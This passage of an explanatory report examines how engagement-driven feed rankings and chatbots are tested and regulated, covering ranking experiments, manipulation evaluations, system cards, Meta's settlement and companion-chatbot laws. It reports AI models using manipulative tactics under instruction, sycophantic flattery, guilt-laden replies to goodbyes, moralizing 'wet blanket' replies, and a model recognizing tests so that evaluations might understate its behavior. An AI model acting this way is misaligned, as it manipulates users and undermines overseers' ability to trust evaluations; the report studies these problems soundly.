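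Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect on engagement would be small, but their figures don't rule out a loss that a company would care about. When hostile posts were moved down, people reshared 38% less and liked 16% less than the comparison group. When hostile posts increased, both rates were higher. There were so few reshares that differences of this size could be due to chance, but they could also reflect a real loss of engagement.

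They also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, while political posts in general got more than other posts. A ranking could therefore spread hostility as a by-product of spreading politics. But Efstratiou and colleagues' analysis of Twitter in early 2023 found that agitating accounts gained visibility while political ones lost it. The first study measured what users responded to, while Efstratiou and colleagues measured what the ranking showed them, and X may have changed its ranking between the two studies.

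### Five alternative rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer trial on Facebook, X and Reddit, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly gave 9,386 people either the platforms' own rankings or one of five alternatives:

- moving up posts and comments with qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning;
- doing the same while moving down insults, outrage and other toxic material;
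- replacing political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value;
- adding news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

Together, the five versions reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, which is tiny. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Two versions had significant effects individually. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, and moving constructive posts up while moving toxic ones down reduced it by 0.042.

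Compared with the control group, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The claim in the paper's subtitle of less polarization "without sacrificing engagement" is true of X and of the three platforms combined, but not of time spent on Facebook or Reddit.

Nobody knows why X was different. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford speculates that X's content had become so infuriating that the alternatives were a relief. If so, the platform's ranking was performing poorly even on the measure it was designed to maximize. Or X may not have been trying to maximize time on desktop computers. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the figures may miss time that participants shifted between phone and desktop.

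Users reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations on four questions about recent good and bad experiences on the platforms. The versions that added news or contradicted stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. A company that tested the news version on user satisfaction would reject it, even though it was among the best at reducing hostility. The version that moved toxic posts down reduced hostility about as much, without a significant decline in reported experience.

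Stray and colleagues expect that changing a platform's ranking for everyone would bring larger benefits, because politicians and publishers would then have less reason to write hostile posts. Their prediction fits what the Polish party told Facebook, but this trial couldn't test it.

### Ranking by survey answers

The extensions changed what people saw, but the platforms kept optimizing for the same things. Meta has changed the objective, at least slightly, by adding predicted survey answers to the ranking of Reels, its short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company asks a random sample of viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict the ratings from signals the main system already computes. The ranking system then modestly boosts videos with high predicted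 ratings and moves those with low ones down.

In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. So changing the objective reduced unwanted content, as expected from the diagnosis, but only slightly. The survey score is one input among many, and the old engagement signals still have most of the influence.

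The rise in survey ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same survey question. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update had a similar flaw. The engagement figures don't have this problem. They suggest that users were less interested than they could have been when Meta relied on its earlier signals, which is possible in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

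Some surveys are another way to predict engagement rather than an alternative to it. Also at Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted next-day return visits better than clicks, likes or other survey questions did. In a 14-day test, a ranking that used these predictions improved retention, engagement and content quality. However, someone who felt unable to stay away could truthfully answer "very likely".

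Other researchers have let users say what they want in more detail. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people described their ideal feed in an interview, and 48% preferred the resulting feed to the baseline, while 29% preferred the baseline. Filling in a form instead gave no clear advantage. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), feeds that young adults arranged for themselves differed from an engagement-maximizing feed even more than random ones did. They still contained about as much material from the other political side as the engagement-maximizing feed, unlike the stated-preference timeline that Milli and colleagues built on Twitter. These participants said they wanted diverse views, and people who don't might arrange their feeds differently.

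### Testing chatbots before launch

For chatbots, the main countermeasure is to test for the behavior before release and hold back a model that fails. OpenAI promised to do this for sycophancy after the April 2025 update. This countermeasure works only if the test covers the behavior, and the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on a few gullible users shows that such coverage is hard to guarantee.

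#### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro. It distinguishes propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, which is how much the model changes what people believe or do. A model might score high on one and low on the other.

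The tests involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Gemini, which had secret instructions to steer them toward a particular choice. In half of these conversations the instructions called for manipulative tactics, and in the other half they prohibited deception. Afterward, participants could back their choice by giving up part of a bonus payment.

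In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the instructions called for one, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. In the investment conversations, manipulation strengthened existing beliefs more, and in the supplement conversations it was better at reversing them.

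A company therefore can't substitute a count of tactics for a measure of efficacy, or the reverse. Counting tactics takes few resources and can be done before launch, while measuring efficacy requires thousands of people. The count also depends on who is talking to the model, since rates were higher in conversations with simulated users than with real ones.

The DeepMind test would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery, which is not among the eight tactics it covers. Those include appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. The model in the test was also given the goal of changing one decision, not of making someone want to talk again. Some companion apps do something close to appealing to guilt when a user says goodbye, so the test could be adapted by giving the model the goal of prolonging the conversation and measuring how long people stay.

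#### Results for recent models

In a June 2026 system card, a document in which companies publish test results, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, which the company calls "wet blanket" responses, became slightly more common. This is what one would expect if training against flattery sometimes goes too far.

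Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that tests could largely be told apart from real use by the model's internal activity. If a model flattered less whenever it suspected a test, the test would understate how much it flatters in real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this kind on behavior.

On user well-being, Anthropic found little overall change in its larger models. It described Mythos 5 and Fable 5, also from June, as similar to their predecessors, but with some worse replies to users who discussed suicide or self-harm. It largely dealt with these by editing the system prompt on its own website. In July, it rated Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8.

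OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance in October 2025, when it compared two versions of GPT-5. The test checks whether replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, answered difficult requests more safely than its predecessor and kept more consistent limits for users under 18. Those gains mostly concern harmful requests, a different problem from flattering ordinary users. In a correction to its alignment results, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

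These companies all grade their own models on tests they designed. Their claims of improvement compare a model with the same company's previous one, so they can't be used to rank Claude against ChatGPT or Gemini. They also can't show whether users favored the improved model. Evidence on that would come from an A/B test in which the less flattering model lost, and from what the company then decided to release.

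### The Meta settlement

On August 26, 2026, eight days into a trial in California, Meta agreed to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled families about the risks. The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion. A separate deal with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The main agreement still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it.

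California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms for users under 18. They include:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications at night or during school hours, by default;
- no display of the number of likes or reactions (JURIST describes this as a default setting rather than a ban);
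- the option of a feed that is not personalized.

Most of these terms limit how much teenagers use the apps but don't change what the ranking rewards. Once a teenager reaches the two-hour limit, Meta gains nothing that day from showing them something more gripping. Meta still gains from every minute before the limit, and it can still rank posts by likes that it no longer displays.

The non-personalized feed removes the engagement objective, but teenagers have to choose it. Most of the X users Gauthier and colleagues studied had stayed with the algorithmic feed even though a chronological one was available. The 2020 experiment on Facebook suggests that teenagers who switch would spend less time on the site but see more untrustworthy content.

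The agreement also includes terms meant to keep users from moving to competitors. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta will owe about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay the same amount between them. Meta's daily limit would then fall to one hour, and its nightly block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

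It is too early to know the limits' effects. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff, and will publish summaries of its findings. Because the limits end at 18, the auditor could compare users just below that age with users just above it, who should otherwise be much alike. Lower use among the younger group would show that the limits reduce use. The auditor would also need surveys to find out whether those teenagers slept or felt better.

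### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026. Both require companies to make clear that the companion is not human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that the companion is not human. California requires the same reminder at the same interval for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break.

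An early version of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage people to use a companion more, but legislators removed that part before passing the bill. The two laws therefore deal with disclosure and emergencies, and leave companies free to train companions on how long users keep talking. A reminder after three hours also would not stop a companion from being clingy when a user says goodbye after ten minutes.

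Little is known about whether the laws have changed anything. Under the California law, companies must start reporting in July 2027 how often they refer users to crisis services. Those counts will give some information about emergencies, but they won't measure dependence.

### Whether subscriptions remove the incentive

Advertising gives a company a direct reason to hold people's attention, since each extra minute is a chance to show another ad. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified at the August trial that if people step away from the product, "they are not going to make any money". In the toxic-content experiment, hiding hostile text cut the ads people saw on Facebook by 27%.

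A company that sells a chatbot for a flat monthly fee seems to have the opposite incentive, because each extra message uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue. Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it promised to keep ads out of Claude. The same month, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for Americans on the free version and the cheapest subscription.

A company that sells subscriptions has little reason to maximize the minutes people spend in its app, but it still wants them to return regularly, because people who stop opening an app eventually cancel. OpenAI set its late-2025 target for daily users before ChatGPT carried any ads. Replika and Character.AI sell subscriptions, and both used manipulative replies to goodbyes in De Freitas and colleagues' audit. Some people who campaigned for GPT-4o were paying for it, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep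 a model it considered too flattering.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that charging by use, as AI companies do with many business customers, rewards continued interaction even when a person would be better off with less. Subscriptions probably weaken the incentive to prolong a conversation, but they do much less to weaken the incentive to be liked, which produces flattery. Ads may bring back the first incentive without removing the second. OpenAI could check this by comparing the model's behavior in long conversations before and after ads arrived, such as how often it ends a reply with a teaser.

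### Training for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose a more thorough change to the objective. They want AI companies to offer an opt-in mode that optimizes for how users fare over weeks or months. The company would measure delayed outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress toward the user's own goals. Users would also choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that helps them think, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule it.

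Detecting an effect on well-being takes a lot of people. For an 80% chance of finding a difference of d standard deviations between two versions, a simple comparison needs about

people in each group = 15.7 / d²

The trial of Flourish, the wellness app, found effects of 0.04. Detecting effects that small would require about 9,800 people in each group. A large company could recruit that many, but they would also have to answer the follow-up survey. In Stray and colleagues' trial, 16,823 people completed the first survey and 3,739 completed the last. If those who felt worst were the least likely to reply, the results would look too good.

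Training is even harder, because the company needs to know which replies helped. The students in Jain and colleagues' study asked a chatbot about 90 questions in two weeks. If one of them reported feeling better at the end, the cause might be one reply, all 90 or passing an exam. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and rates a single reply, which is largely why companies train on it.

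A company's conclusion about a countermeasure also depends on which outcome it uses to define well-being, because the countermeasures tested often improved one outcome and worsened another. Adding news reduced hostility but gave people a slightly worse experience. Hiding toxic posts made people's own writing more civil, but a later trial found that it made them lonelier.

A well-being score would also be a proxy. A chatbot trained on questionnaires could learn to help people or to persuade them that it had helped. Asking users whether they value the chatbot would not show which it had learned, because Kirk and colleagues' trial found that people became more interested in having an AI companion while their emotional health stayed the same. Better checks would come from outside the conversation, such as whether users met the goals they had set or how often they saw their friends, but collecting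 that information would mean monitoring people more closely than many would accept.

Letting users choose the mode avoids imposing the company's idea of a good life on anyone, but the people who most want constant agreement are the least likely to switch it on. A company could learn more by making the mode the default for a random group of consenting users, telling them what it does and letting them turn it off. It could then see how many kept it after a month, and whether they were doing better than the people who never had it.
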